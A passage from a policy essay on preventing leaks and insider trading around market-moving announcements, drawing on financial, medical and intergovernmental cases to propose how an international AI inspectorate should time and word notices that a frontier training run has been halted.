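A news lock-up is a closed room where people read a report before its release and cannot communicate with anyone outside. Lock-ups look more effective than promises of secrecy, but the groups being compared are very small. Prices also drifted before two of the four announcements that no journalist saw early, so early press access can't be the whole explanation. The publisher seems to matter more. Prices drifted before four of the 13 announcements released under federal security rules, compared with five of the seven from private organisations.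 Kurov and colleagues don't claim to have proved leaks, because the drift could also come from traders who collect their own data and forecast well.

The lockup rooms themselves had security gaps. At the Department of Labor, one person used a phone that should have been in a container, and news companies installed computer equipment that officials couldn't check. One supposed news outlet's business was sending data to financial firms over fast connections.

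Bernile, Hu and Tang (2016), in *Can information be locked up?*, studied trading during the lock-ups themselves, from September 1997 to June 2013. They covered 126 interest rate announcements by the Federal Reserve, 25 of which surprised investors, and 189 announcements each of employment, consumer prices and gross domestic product (GDP). Their measure was the order imbalance,

(purchases − sales) / (purchases + sales),

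where a purchase is a trade that the buyer initiated and a sale is one that the seller initiated. In the half hour before a surprise from the Fed, the imbalance leaned towards the side that was about to profit, by 8 to 9 percentage points more than before an unsurprising announcement. It did not lean that way in the half hour before the lock-up began. The traders' estimated profit was between $4.5 million and $210.5 million, a range so wide that it mainly shows how little anyone can know about who was informed.

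Bernile and colleagues found no informed trading before the other three announcements, but Kurov and colleagues found price drift before two of the three GDP releases. The results are compatible, because the GDP drift appeared only in bond futures, while Bernile and colleagues tested those announcements mainly with stock futures. A body that watched only the developer's shares for signs of a leak could similarly miss trading in a supplier's bonds.

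### Britain stops showing officials the figures

The most convincing test of any control comes from Britain, where ministers and officials used to see economic statistics 24 hours before the public. Full Fact's *421 officials wrongly given early access to trade figures* reports that 53 officials normally saw the trade figures early and up to 103 saw the employment figures. Once, the trade figures went to 421 officials who had no right to them. The lists were shortened in early 2017, but the national statistician, John Pullinger, concluded that this did not deal with the risks, according to PoliticsHome's *Ministers' early access to official statistics comes to an end*. He ended the practice on 1 July 2017.

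*Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading* (Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe, 2022) compared how the pound moved against the dollar around ten British announcements before and after July 2017, using data from 2012 to 2019. Officials had seen four of the market-moving announcements early, and before July 2017 the pound drifted ahead of three of those four. A typical surprise in retail sales moved the pound by 0.22%, of which 0.10% came before publication. Two private business surveys also moved the pound, but nobody had early access to them and the pound did not drift before their release.

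After the change, the drift before the four official statistics were released fell by about 94%. The reaction at release grew by 32%, as one would expect if less of the news had leaked beforehand.

The study covers only about 30 releases of each statistic after the change, and it doesn't identify a leaker. But the statistics themselves stayed the same, and there is no obvious reason why private forecasters would suddenly have become less accurate in July 2017. The statistics office also kept its lock-ups, where journalists saw the figures in a guarded room. Officials had the figures for a day and could move around freely, so they are much more likely suspects than the journalists.

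Britain still allows exceptions, for instance for Bank of England staff who must set interest rates just before a release, and ONS, the statistics office, publishes each exception. The same test, whether someone has to act before the release, would work well for AI capability findings. It would give early access to an engineer who has to switch off the chips, but not to a minister who wants time to prepare a statement.

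### Credit ratings on Friday evenings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a government is to repay its debts. Since 2013, EU law has required them to publish a calendar of their sovereign ratings for the year ahead. They must release the ratings on Fridays, after European markets close. An agency may depart from the calendar if it has to, but it must explain why. Until publication, a rating counts as inside information, and the agency must keep a list of everyone with access to it.

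The agency must also tell the government the result at least a full working day before publication, during office hours. A finance ministry that hears on Thursday therefore knows the rating throughout Friday's trading. As with bank stress tests, advance notice can help catch mistakes. On Friday 5 August 2011, the US Treasury found a $2 trillion error in Standard & Poor's calculations for the country's rating. The agency corrected the error but still lowered the rating that evening. By then, reporters had already said that officials expected a downgrade.

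Research cited by Bernile and colleagues found that news of sovereign rating changes reached some investors well before the public. Another study, cited by Kurov and colleagues, found that currencies react less to a rating change when people have already traded on it. The first study appeared only a year after the Friday rule began, so it can hardly show whether the rule works.

A release calendar cannot prevent technical mistakes. In November 2011, Standard & Poor's sent some subscribers an automatic message wrongly implying that it had downgraded France. The European regulator later censured the agency for weak controls. An inspectorate that prepared "trigger met" and "trigger not met" notices in advance could make the same mistake.

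### A doctor and a chemist

Medicine has something very like a halt trigger. In many drug trials, neither the patients nor the company knows who is receiving the drug. A small independent committee reviews the results during the trial and can recommend stopping it if the drug is harmful, or if it works so well that withholding it would be wrong. The company can't see these interim results.

Sidney Gilman, a neurologist at the University of Michigan, chaired the safety committee for a trial of bapineuzumab, an Alzheimer's drug developed by Elan and Wyeth. He also earned about $1,000 an hour consulting for investors through an expert network, a company that sells conversations with specialists. One of his clients was Mathew Martoma, a fund manager at a unit of SAC Capital. In July 2008 the drug companies gave Gilman the main results about two weeks early so he could present them at a conference,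 and he passed them to Martoma. The fund sold its shares in both companies and bet against them, gaining about $275 million, including avoided losses. Prosecutors charged Martoma more than four years later, and he was sentenced to nine years in prison.

The committee's independence protected the trial from the companies, but it did not stop the chairman, Gilman, from leaking results in paid conversations with investors. Specialists who can judge a frontier model are also rare, and hedge funds would pay well to talk to them. A ban on paid conversations with investors would be easy to impose and would have blocked the route Gilman used.

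Cheng Yi Liang, a chemist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), looked up pending drug decisions in an internal database and traded on them himself before 27 announcements about 19 companies, gaining more than $3.6 million. The agency restricted its employees' ownership of drug company shares and required him to disclose his investments, but he traded through accounts in other people's names and did not disclose them. Database records helped investigators connect what he had read to his trades, but did not prevent him from reading it.

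These two cases can't show how common such trading is. A 2011 study of cancer drugs found that in the 120 trading days before a large trial's results came out, share prices rose by about 14% on average if the results were good and barely changed if they were bad. Leaks could explain that difference, but so could trading by investors who understood the science.

### When governments hold the draft

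A treaty body would have to share its drafts with governments, as several international organisations already do.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examines its members' economies and publishes most of its reports with their consent. A government can ask it to delete highly market-sensitive passages, such as views on where the exchange rate is heading or whether a bank is solvent. The passage must be nonpublic, relevant to markets in the near term, and specific enough to risk a disruptive reaction. Embarrassment alone is not a reason for deletion. The rule limits how markets might react to the published report, but the full version still goes to the Fund's board, where every member country is represented. Deleting the market-sensitive passage from a report on AI capabilities would usually mean deleting the finding itself.

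The Fund also forbids staff to use or pass on unpublished information for private gain and restricts their short-term speculation in assets such as currencies and gold. There seems to be no public study of whether these rules work. Other IMF material has leaked. In April 2016, WikiLeaks published the transcript of an internal call in which senior IMF officials discussed Greece's debt negotiations.

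The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, lists countries with weak defences against money laundering. One IMF working paper estimated that being on the "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. About 40 members decide by consensus at meetings held three times a year, and the task force publishes the lists as soon as each meeting ends. This leaves little time for leaks after a meeting, but meetings last several days and news can leak before they end. During the February 2018 meeting, Pakistan's foreign minister announced on Twitter that his country had won a three-month reprieve. Within days, members had agreed to put Pakistan on the grey list from June. Anyone who had bought Pakistani shares because of the tweet would have relied on inaccurate information from a genuine insider.

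The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the worst record on leaks. Before each quarterly board meeting, it sends governments restricted reports on Iran's nuclear programme. News agencies in Vienna usually quote them within hours, and a research institute in Washington often posts the full text. By the time member states formally decide whether to make the reports public, the contents are usually already out.

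The Task Force and the IAEA each give dozens of governments the same document. The Task Force keeps its decisions fairly quiet for a few days, mostly because it publishes them before there is much time for leaks. The IAEA's reports go to many delegations that have something to gain from publicity, and nobody seems to face consequences for leaking them. The draft treaty would give full access to two governments, fewer than receive the IAEA's reports, but they would hold the information for far longer.

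### Nvidia in November 2026

News of an investigation can move a share price before there is any result to leak. On Tuesday 17 November 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC was investigating Nvidia. That Friday, Reuters cited two people briefed on the matter as saying that enforcement staff were examining possible accounting problems. Nvidia's shares were down 12% that afternoon (Phillips, 2026, *Nvidia Stock Plunges 12% After Reuters Reports an SEC Probe*) and closed at $125.53, down 14.01% (Ma, 2026, *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*). With about 24 billion shares outstanding, the company lost roughly $500 billion in market value.

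The SEC had announced nothing about its inquiry into Nvidia's accounting, which The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) describes as confidential and in its early stages. Many inquiries close without charges, and this one may too, according to Dina's *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (2026).

The inquiry doesn't explain the whole fall. A market ticker accompanying Phillips's article showed the S&P 500 down 2.97%, apparently on the same day. If Nvidia moves twice as far as the market, as assumed earlier, the market's drop accounts for about 6 points of Nvidia's fall and leaves an abnormal return of −8%. Nvidia was also finishing its seventh straight losing week, its chief executive Jensen Huang had recently left, and other damaging reports about the company had appeared. Still, even half of the remaining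 8% would be a very large reaction to news of an inquiry.

Reuters could not establish when the SEC had opened the inquiry, so outsiders can't tell how long insiders could have traded on knowledge of it. An AI inspectorate would face the same suspicion of insider trading if a newspaper revealed an inspection weeks after it began.

The suspicion can also be wrong. On Monday 23 November, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang and the shares soared. A post on X, seen by millions of people, then claimed that an unknown buyer had made $312 million by spending $3.4 million the previous Friday on options that would pay off if Nvidia rose above $160 by Monday. Raw Story's *Who made a 9,000 percent killing on Nvidia?* (2026), drawing on the New York Times, reports that two firms that track options found less than $100,000 of matching trades that Friday. The industry body that compiles American options trades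 had no record of the purchase either. The account that posted the claim, which sells trading tips, offered no evidence.

There were better grounds for suspicion elsewhere, in bets that did take place. The analytics firm Bubblemaps identified two groups of Polymarket accounts that had made more than $340,000 by betting on Huang's return. The bets were well timed, but that does not prove the bettors had inside information.

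A central record of all American options trades, collected by one organisation, made it possible to discredit the options story in about two days. No equivalent record covers every exchange worldwide where someone could bet on a finding. The inspectorate would need an agreement with securities regulators to check such rumours quickly, since its own denial would convince few of the people who already distrusted it.

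### Which controls would transfer

The evidence for the usual controls is uneven.

| Control | What it would mean for a finding | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Small drafting groups | Only people with a task to do see the draft | Good: Britain's drift nearly disappeared after 2017 |
| Insider lists | A dated record of everyone who knows | Helps investigations; no clear evidence of prevention |
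| Access logs | A record of who opened which file, and when | Helped in the Liang case, after years of trading |
| Trading bans | Staff may not own or bet on the companies affected | Plausible, but evaded by Liang |
| Blind trusts | A trustee manages officials' investments without consulting them | Little direct evidence |
| Market surveillance | Exchanges and regulators look for unusual trades | Catches some traders and probably misses most |

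Simple arithmetic shows why the size of the group matters so much. Suppose each person who sees a draft has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people leaks is

1 − 0.995ⁿ.

If each person who sees a report has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% for 10 people, 22% for 50 and 39% for 100. Halving a list of 100 therefore still leaves a serious risk, and if 50 people see a new report every month, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 95%. The 0.5% is invented, and people do not leak independently, but the calculation fits Britain's experience that shorter lists were not enough. An inspectorate could also do only so much, because if 500 people at the developer know that their run has stopped, the chance of a leak is about 92%, however careful the inspectors are.

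Trading bans need careful timing. Shivaram Rajgopal and Roger White studied share trades by SEC employees and found that their sales tended to come before prices fell, including before enforcement actions. The SEC replied that its ethics rules often required staff to sell shares in a company before working on an investigation of it. If so, the rules made employees sell just before bad news. An AI inspectorate should make evaluators sell their AI shares when it hires them, long before it assigns them to a case.

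A ban should also cover options, prediction markets and crypto contracts, as well as the accounts of spouses and dependent children. The Fed offers a model for senior staff. Two presidents of its regional banks left in 2021 after their trading became public, and the Fed then barred senior officials from buying individual shares. They must give 45 days' notice of permitted trades and hold investments for at least a year. That much notice would prevent officials from profiting from most early knowledge of a finding, but it wouldn't prevent them from tipping off a friend.

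A blind trust solves only part of the problem, because an official who places Nvidia shares in one still knows about them until the trustee sells, and can still open another account. For most evaluators, a ban on owning individual AI shares would be simpler and cheaper. A blind trust makes more sense for a wealthy director whose investments are too complicated to sell at once.

Surveillance can catch people who never signed anything, but it misses many cases. Vinay Patel and Tālis Putniņš, two finance researchers, estimate that insider trading takes place before about one in five American mergers, and that there is at least four times as much of it as prosecutors pursue. Nobody can observe the missed cases, so the estimate depends on their statistical model. Surveillance would work better if the inspectorate gave regulators its insider list to match against brokerage records. The inspectorate's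 immunity might prevent regulators from demanding the list, so the treaty should require the inspectorate to hand it over.

Except for small groups and access logs, these controls are aimed mainly at people who want money. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling confidential information. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that they were safety researchers who had allegedly given the information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI has not named them or said what kind of information it was, and Riley mentions no allegation of trading.

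A trading ban would not prevent a disclosure of this kind, and the threat of dismissal may not deter someone who thinks lives are at stake. The inspectorate could let staff who believe a finding is being suppressed complain to an official outside their chain of command, who would have to answer within days. None of the evidence above shows that this would work, but it would at least address the reason for the leak.

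## When and how should a finding be announced?

A dangerous training run should stop as soon as evaluators are confident that it has met a halt trigger. The developer should also get a chance to show that the evaluators are wrong, but that takes days, and each day more people learn the result and could trade on it. No timetable removes this conflict, but it is easier to manage if the body treats stopping a run and announcing the reason as separate acts. If the finding proves wrong, the body can let the run resume after some chips have sat idle, but it can't undo the share sales that an announcement has already caused.

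### What each day of waiting costs

The earlier leak calculation counted people but not days. Suppose instead that each person who knows the result has the same small probability *p* of leaking it on any given day. If *N* people know for *D* days, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^(N × D).

Suppose each person who knows about a finding has an independent 0.01% chance of leaking it each day. If 200 people know for ten days (2,000 person-days), the chance of a leak is about 18%. If 40 people know for three days (120 person-days), it is about 1.2%. When the risk is this small, halving either the number of people or the number of days roughly halves it.

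The 0.01% is again invented, and the formula again assumes that people leak independently, which may be wrong. Evaluators who think their superiors are burying a result may all be tempted to leak it at once, and a single stolen password could expose a file that 200 people had kept secret. Suppose nine findings in ten are uncontroversial, with a daily leak rate of 0.005% per person, and the tenth is disputed, with a rate of 0.055%, so that the average is still 0.01%. Over 2,000 person-days, the chance of a leak is then about 10% for an uncontroversial finding and 67% for the disputed one, or 15% overall. The simple formula slightly overstates the average risk but badly understates the risk for disputed findings, which matter most.

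It also counts all leaks equally. A leak to a newspaper reaches all investors at roughly the same time, while a leak to one hedge fund can go unnoticed for weeks and does more damage to everyone else.

### Four ways to time it

The simplest design is to publish as soon as the evaluators sign their draft and to stop the run at the same time. Few people would know beforehand, and the developer would have no secret to keep from its shareholders. But some drafts will be wrong. Suppose a developer's shares fall from $100 to $70 on the news and return to $100 three days later, when the body withdraws its finding. A fund that had bought with borrowed money, and whose broker forced it to sell at $70, has permanently lost $30 a share. Thieves would also learn from immediate publication which model is worth stealing, perhaps before the developer has secured it.

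The body could instead hold each result until the exchanges close for the day or the weekend, so that investors have time to read the announcement before trading. If the run continued in the meantime, though, the body would be putting investors' convenience ahead of safety. A weekend release also gives less protection than it once did, because some markets no longer close.

Fixed decision dates would remove a different source of information, the timing of the announcement. If the body published a result for every developer on the first Friday of each month, including "no finding", investors would learn nothing from the fact that it was about to publish. Regulators would also know which days to watch for unusual trades. This is the best design for all-clears but a poor one for danger, because a run that met the trigger at a random moment would wait 15 days on average for a monthly date, or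 about 45 days for a quarterly one. A developer could also time its riskiest work to begin just after a date had passed. If "no finding" could mean either "cleared" or "still under examination", the body would have to use the same phrase for both, because any difference would reveal the examination.

The last design is a sealed interim halt, in which the body secretly orders the run to stop, hears the developer, and then publishes a decision. American judges can similarly issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires after 14 days. For a training run, the deadline should end the secrecy and leave the halt in place. Otherwise a dangerous run could resume because the body was slow to decide.

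A sealed halt protects safety and the developer's right to reply, at investors' expense. If $5 billion of the developer's shares change hands each day and the finding will lower their price by 30%, buyers overpay by $4.5 billion over three days, mostly to sellers who know no more than they do. A sealed halt also involves telling far more people than a confidential draft does.

The table compares the designs, assuming that 40 people know of the finding under the first three. The figure for the sealed halt comes from the sample timetable at the end of this section.

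| Design | Average wait for publication | Does the run continue meanwhile? | Person-days | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | About 6 hours | No | 10 | 0.1% |
| Next weekend | 1.8 days | Yes | 70 | 0.7% |
| Monthly dates | 15 days | Yes | 600 | 6% |
| Sealed halt | 3 days | No | 890 | 8.5% |

On these numbers, immediate publication protects best against leaks, and it would be the right choice if drafts were almost never wrong, but tests of AI capabilities are not that reliable. For findings that a run has met a trigger, the best compromise is probably a sealed halt of a few days, with publication at a weekend. Routine all-clears should come out on fixed dates.

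### How much "after the close" still means

On Sunday 6 December 2026, American exchanges began trading shares through the night. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Exchanges Launch 23-Hour Trading, Five Days a Week* (2026) lists Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, Cboe EDGX, MEMX and 24X. Trading now runs from 9 p.m. on Sunday to 8 p.m. on Friday, New York time, with a one-hour pause at 8 p.m. from Monday to Thursday. The 4 p.m. close still sets the official price, but the exchanges keep trading for four hours after a 4 p.m. release, such as that of the Fed's stress test results.

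Trading also continues during the evening pause. Blue Ocean, a private trading venue, opens at 8 p.m. and handles about 90% of overnight off-exchange share trading, according to InvestmentNews' *Round-the-clock trading is coming, but retail investors are already there*. Options used to be a partial exception, but the SEC has now approved trading in single-company options outside regular hours as well, InvestmentNews' *Cboe gets SEC green light to trade single-stock options before and after* reports.

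Only the weekend is left, and it is shorter than it looks. The table shows a winter weekend in New York time. *Price Discovery around Stock Market Reopenings* (Wang and Liu, 2026) gives the American reopening times before the exchanges joined in.

| New York time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Friday, 8 p.m. | US exchanges stop trading |
| Saturday and Sunday | Crypto exchanges and prediction markets stay open |
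| Sunday, 6 p.m. | Futures on the S&P 500 reopen |
| Sunday, 7 p.m. | Tokyo and Seoul open |
| Sunday, 8 p.m. | Blue Ocean opens |
| Sunday, 9 p.m. | The five US exchanges open |
| Monday, 3 a.m. | Frankfurt and Amsterdam open |
| Monday, 9.30 a.m. | Regular US trading begins |

An announcement at 8 p.m. on Friday therefore gives shareholders 49 hours before the American exchanges reopen. Few would wait for Monday's regular session. On 14 September, after the weekend of Amodei's first essay, Micron and Sandisk were already down 6% by 9.18 a.m. (Moadel, 2026, *Memory Stocks Lead AI Selloff as Anthropic and OpenAI Chiefs Urge Slower*).

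Overnight trading is still small but growing fast. It made up 0.8% of American share trading in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.1% in 2021, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). EconoTimes cites an SEC staff memorandum that puts the daily average in August at $7.4 billion, more than three times the figure a year earlier. Foreign account holders traded 37% of the shares that changed hands overnight in the second quarter, but only 10% of those in regular hours. Access from Asia seems to matter a lot. Speakers at a roundtable held by SIFMA (2026), a trade association for American securities firms, said that overnight volumes rose four- to fivefold within a month after South Korean investors regained access.

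Prices swing more at night because there are fewer buyers and sellers, and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) warns listed companies to expect this. The exchanges limit the swings by rejecting overnight orders that are too far from the last prices of the day. Cooley's *24-Hour Trading* describes the limit as generally 20% in either direction. A capability finding could easily push a share price past that limit. If a developer's shares closed at $100 and investors now thought them worth $70, the exchanges would accept no overnight orders below $80. Nobody would want to buy at $80, so holders would be unable to sell on those exchanges until the morning session.

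### The weekend traders

Crypto exchanges never close, and many offer perpetual futures on listed companies. Wang and Liu collected trades in such contracts on 421 American-listed stocks across 22 venues, from February to November 2026. They measured how each contract's price moved between Friday evening and five minutes before Blue Ocean opened on Sunday, then compared that with the stock's price at Monday's regular opening. For each additional percentage point a contract gained over the weekend, the stock opened 0.59 points higher on average.

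Someone who learned of a finding on a Saturday could therefore trade on it at once, and others could infer only part of the news from the price. In the same data, the correlation between the weekend move and the opening move was 0.385, so the weekend move accounts for about 15% of the variation in the opening move. After five minutes of overnight share trading, the weekend price added almost no information beyond the share price.

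Weekend prices seem more useful to oil traders. Armani (2026), in *Hyperliquid priced WTI while futures were shut*, studied 30 weekends on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange, and found that the move in its oil contract explained about three-quarters of where ordinary oil futures reopened. The war with Iran had begun on a Saturday, which gave oil traders good reason to watch the weekend market. A halt order released on a Friday night would give chip investors a similar reason.

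The sums traded are already large enough to tempt an insider. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA On-Chain Contract Trades 1.93% Below Last Regular Close* (2026) reports that on Saturday 28 November, one group of 150 contracts on Hyperliquid had traded $2.38 billion in 24 hours, and the Nvidia contract stood 1.93% below Friday's close. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, points out, though, that Hyperliquid trades less on weekends than on weekdays.

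Weekend prices can also be wrong for mechanical reasons. A crypto exchange needs a reference price to decide when a trader's losses are large enough that it must close the position. With the stock market shut, it may use Friday's closing price, its own contract's price or the prices on rival crypto exchanges, as *When Cross-Venue Agreement Is Not Price Discovery* (2026) describes. Several exchanges can then show similar prices only because they are copying one another. After a surprising finding, forced sales at one exchange could lower the reference price at the next and cause more forced sales there.

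Even so, Friday at 8 p.m. is the best regular time. On any other weeknight, the news would reach thinly traded markets in New York and full trading sessions in Asia within an hour.

### Stopping trading

A trading halt gives investors time to read the news before anyone can buy or sell. In the United States, the exchange where a company has its main listing can halt trading in the company's shares when important news is coming, and the other exchanges follow. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2026), the order approving Nasdaq's longer hours, extends this to the night session. If the main exchange does not halt trading when news breaks at night, investors' only extra protection is the risk warnings that brokers must give them.

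Exchanges rely on companies to warn them of important news. A Nasdaq company that plans to release such news between 7 a.m. and 8 p.m. must notify the exchange at least ten minutes ahead. For news released at other hours, the deadline is 6:50 a.m. The international body would have no such duty because it would not be a listed company, so a treaty should give it one. Simpson Thacher's *Looking Ahead to Extended Trading* (2026) notes that regulators wrote many existing rules for a limited trading day and may have to revisit them.

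The SEC can suspend trading in one company's shares for up to ten business days. It can also close a whole exchange for up to 90 days unless the president objects. Neither power suits a finding very well, because a long suspension would stop investors from selling shares when they needed the money.

Some halts are automatic. During regular hours, trading in a large company's shares pauses for five minutes if the price moves more than 5% away from its recent average and stays there for 15 seconds. FX News Group's *Nasdaq issues reminder on market wide circuit breakers* reports that a 7% fall in the S&P 500 before 3.25 p.m. stops trading in all American shares for 15 minutes. The options and futures exchanges stop too, according to Nasdaq's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Frequently Asked Questions*. A finding would have to frighten investors far more than the news of 14 September did to set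 off this market-wide halt.

If a national regulator in the European Union suspends a share because the company has failed to disclose inside information, it must tell regulators in the other member states, who normally have to suspend the share too. In Hong Kong, a listed company must itself ask for a trading halt if it has inside information and cannot publish it promptly.

No one can order a trading halt everywhere. ASML trades in Amsterdam and New York, TSMC in Taipei and New York, and SoftBank in Tokyo. If New York stopped trading in TSMC while Taipei did not, anyone with an account in Taiwan could sell first. The American exchanges have agreed on common halts for events such as mergers and share splits, as NYSE's *Extended-Hours Trading* (2026) explains, but they have one regulator and knew of the events in advance. An international version would need a dozen regulators to respond within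 minutes, and it would still not cover offshore crypto exchanges. Halting the shares might even make matters worse on those exchanges by removing the only reliable reference price.

Choosing which companies' shares to halt is just as awkward. Halting the developer's shares is easy to justify, but the share prices of its chip supplier, landlord, three main rivals and the investor that owns a tenth of it would move too. A request to halt trading in a rival would also suggest that a finding about that rival was coming next. For a planned announcement, a weekend release achieves most of what a halt would and needs nobody's permission. The body should request halts only in an emergency, and only for the developer and perhaps one or two suppliers that depend on it.

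### What to say when the evidence is secret

The evidence behind a finding may be the most dangerous part of it. A list of the tasks that a model completed, or of the prompts that brought out its best performance, would help another company reach the same capability. It could also contain the developer's trade secrets. Investors need very little of it. They need to know what the body decided, which computers must stop, for how long, and when they will hear more. A notice could be as short as this:

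> The body has found that training run A-17, carried out by the developer named above, met the halt trigger for automated AI research. The run stopped at 8 p.m. New York time on Tuesday 8 June under an interim order. The order covers this run and any copy or continuation of it, but not the developer's other runs or the models it already sells. The run may not resume before Friday 9 July, when the body will publish the result of its review at 8 p.m. The developer disputes the finding. The body is withholding the evidence because it could help others build a similar model.

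The notice has to name the developer so that its rivals aren't harmed by guesses about which company is involved. The exact time of the interim order matters to people who bet on halts. If a prediction market contract pays out on "a halt by 8 June", the exchange needs to know whether a secret order issued that day counts.

A clear statement of scope may do more to calm markets than any amount of evidence. In the earlier example, most of the supplier's 2.65% loss came from the fear of a permanent halt to all frontier training. If the announcement lowered the chance of that from 5% to 1%, the expected fall would be

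0.99 × 0.16% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 0.66%,

and the $750 billion supplier would be worth about $15 billion more than without the reassurance. The body may offer such reassurance only if it is true. If inspectors are already worried about a second run, the notice should describe the order and make no prediction.

Outsiders will reasonably ask why they should believe a conclusion without seeing the evidence. The body could let a few independent reviewers read the file and publish whether they agree with the conclusion and whether the withheld parts were essential to it, as METR did in its assessment of Anthropic. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short string of characters calculated from its contents. Changing even one letter would produce a different string, so a later reviewer could confirm that nobody had rewritten the evidence after the announcement, though not that the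 evidence was good.

Readers must also be able to tell that the notice is real. In January 2024 hackers took over the SEC's account on X and announced that the agency had approved funds holding bitcoin. The price of bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 when the SEC denied the announcement. The SEC did approve the funds the next day. The body should publish notices on its own site, with a digital signature, in every official language at the same minute. It should use the same format for all-clears. Its staff should answer questions only in writing and in public, because an official who clarifies the scope to one analyst creates new inside information.

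### A sample timetable

This timetable starts with a draft on a Tuesday. The number of people who know is a guess, and the last column is that number multiplied by the time until the next step.

| New York time | Step | People who know | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, noon | Evaluators sign the draft, and a second team checks it for errors | 15 | 5 |
| Tuesday, 8 p.m. | The head of the body orders a sealed halt. The developer and its cloud provider stop the run and save a copy. Securities regulators receive a confidential notice | 60 | 60 |
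| Wednesday, 8 p.m. | Delegates receive the draft. By now many of the developer's staff have noticed that the run is idle | 400 | 400 |
| Thursday, 8 p.m. | The developer's written reply is due, and evaluators answer it overnight | 400 | 200 |
| Friday, 8 a.m. | Delegates confirm, amend or reject the draft. Staff prepare the notice | 450 | 225 |
| Friday, 8 p.m. | The body publishes the decision, whatever it is | Everyone | |

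The total is 890 person-days, which gives the 8.5% chance of a leak in the earlier comparison. The developer gets 48 hours to reply. That is harsh, but the reply only needs to address whether the evaluators tested the right model and measured it correctly. Arguments about whether the trigger is sensible can wait for the July review.

Because a draft may arrive on any day, a workable rule would require the body to give the developer at least 48 hours, publish within 96 hours of the start of a sealed halt, and publish at a weekend if one falls between those limits. A halt that begins between Monday at 8 p.m. and Friday at 9 p.m. would allow weekend publication. If it begins on a Saturday, a Sunday or earlier on a Monday, the body would have to publish at 8 p.m. on a weekday, even though Asian markets would be open.

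Most of the person-days come from the developer's own staff, who learn of the halt by watching it happen. The body could pause every large run at random a few times a year, for routine checks of about half a day, so that staff would not know at first whether a pause meant anything. If this kept the number who understood the halt's significance to 100 from Wednesday evening and 150 on Friday, the total would fall to 290 person-days and the chance of a leak to about 3%. A twelve-hour pause in a run on 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each would waste $2.4 million. That is small compared with the market moves at stake, but a developer would want to know why it should pay for other people's secrecy. Random pauses would not disguise a halt for long, so they work only with a short timetable.

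The body also needs a plan for the remaining risk of a leak, including a holding notice drafted in advance. An accurate public report that names the developer or the run should trigger the plan. A duty officer would check the report against the sealed order, then call the main exchange for the developer's shares and ask for a trading halt. Within an hour of the report, the body would publish the notice, stating that an interim order was in force, which run it covered, that the developer had not finished its reply, and when the decision would come. The exchange could let trading resume half an hour later. The original deadline for the decision would stand, so that nobody could shorten the developer's time to reply by leaking.

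A strict promise to confirm true reports within an hour would also help with false ones. An hour of silence would mean that the report was false, so a wrongly accused developer would not have to wait for a denial. If the body instead denied some rumours and stayed silent on others, its silence would confirm the others. Somebody could abuse the promise by publishing guesses about each developer in turn and watching for a response. They would learn the answer when everyone else did, but they might have bet on it first.

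Suspicious trading is harder to deal with when there has been no news report. A surge of bets on a halt could come from an insider or from a rumour. A public response would give the insider's counterparties the information they lacked, but it would also reward the insider immediately. Regulators could ask the exchanges to preserve their records, and if the trades continued, the head of the body could bring publication forward to 8 p.m. that day. The developer would then have less time to reply, and the head would have to decide within a few hours with only the timing of the bets as evidence.
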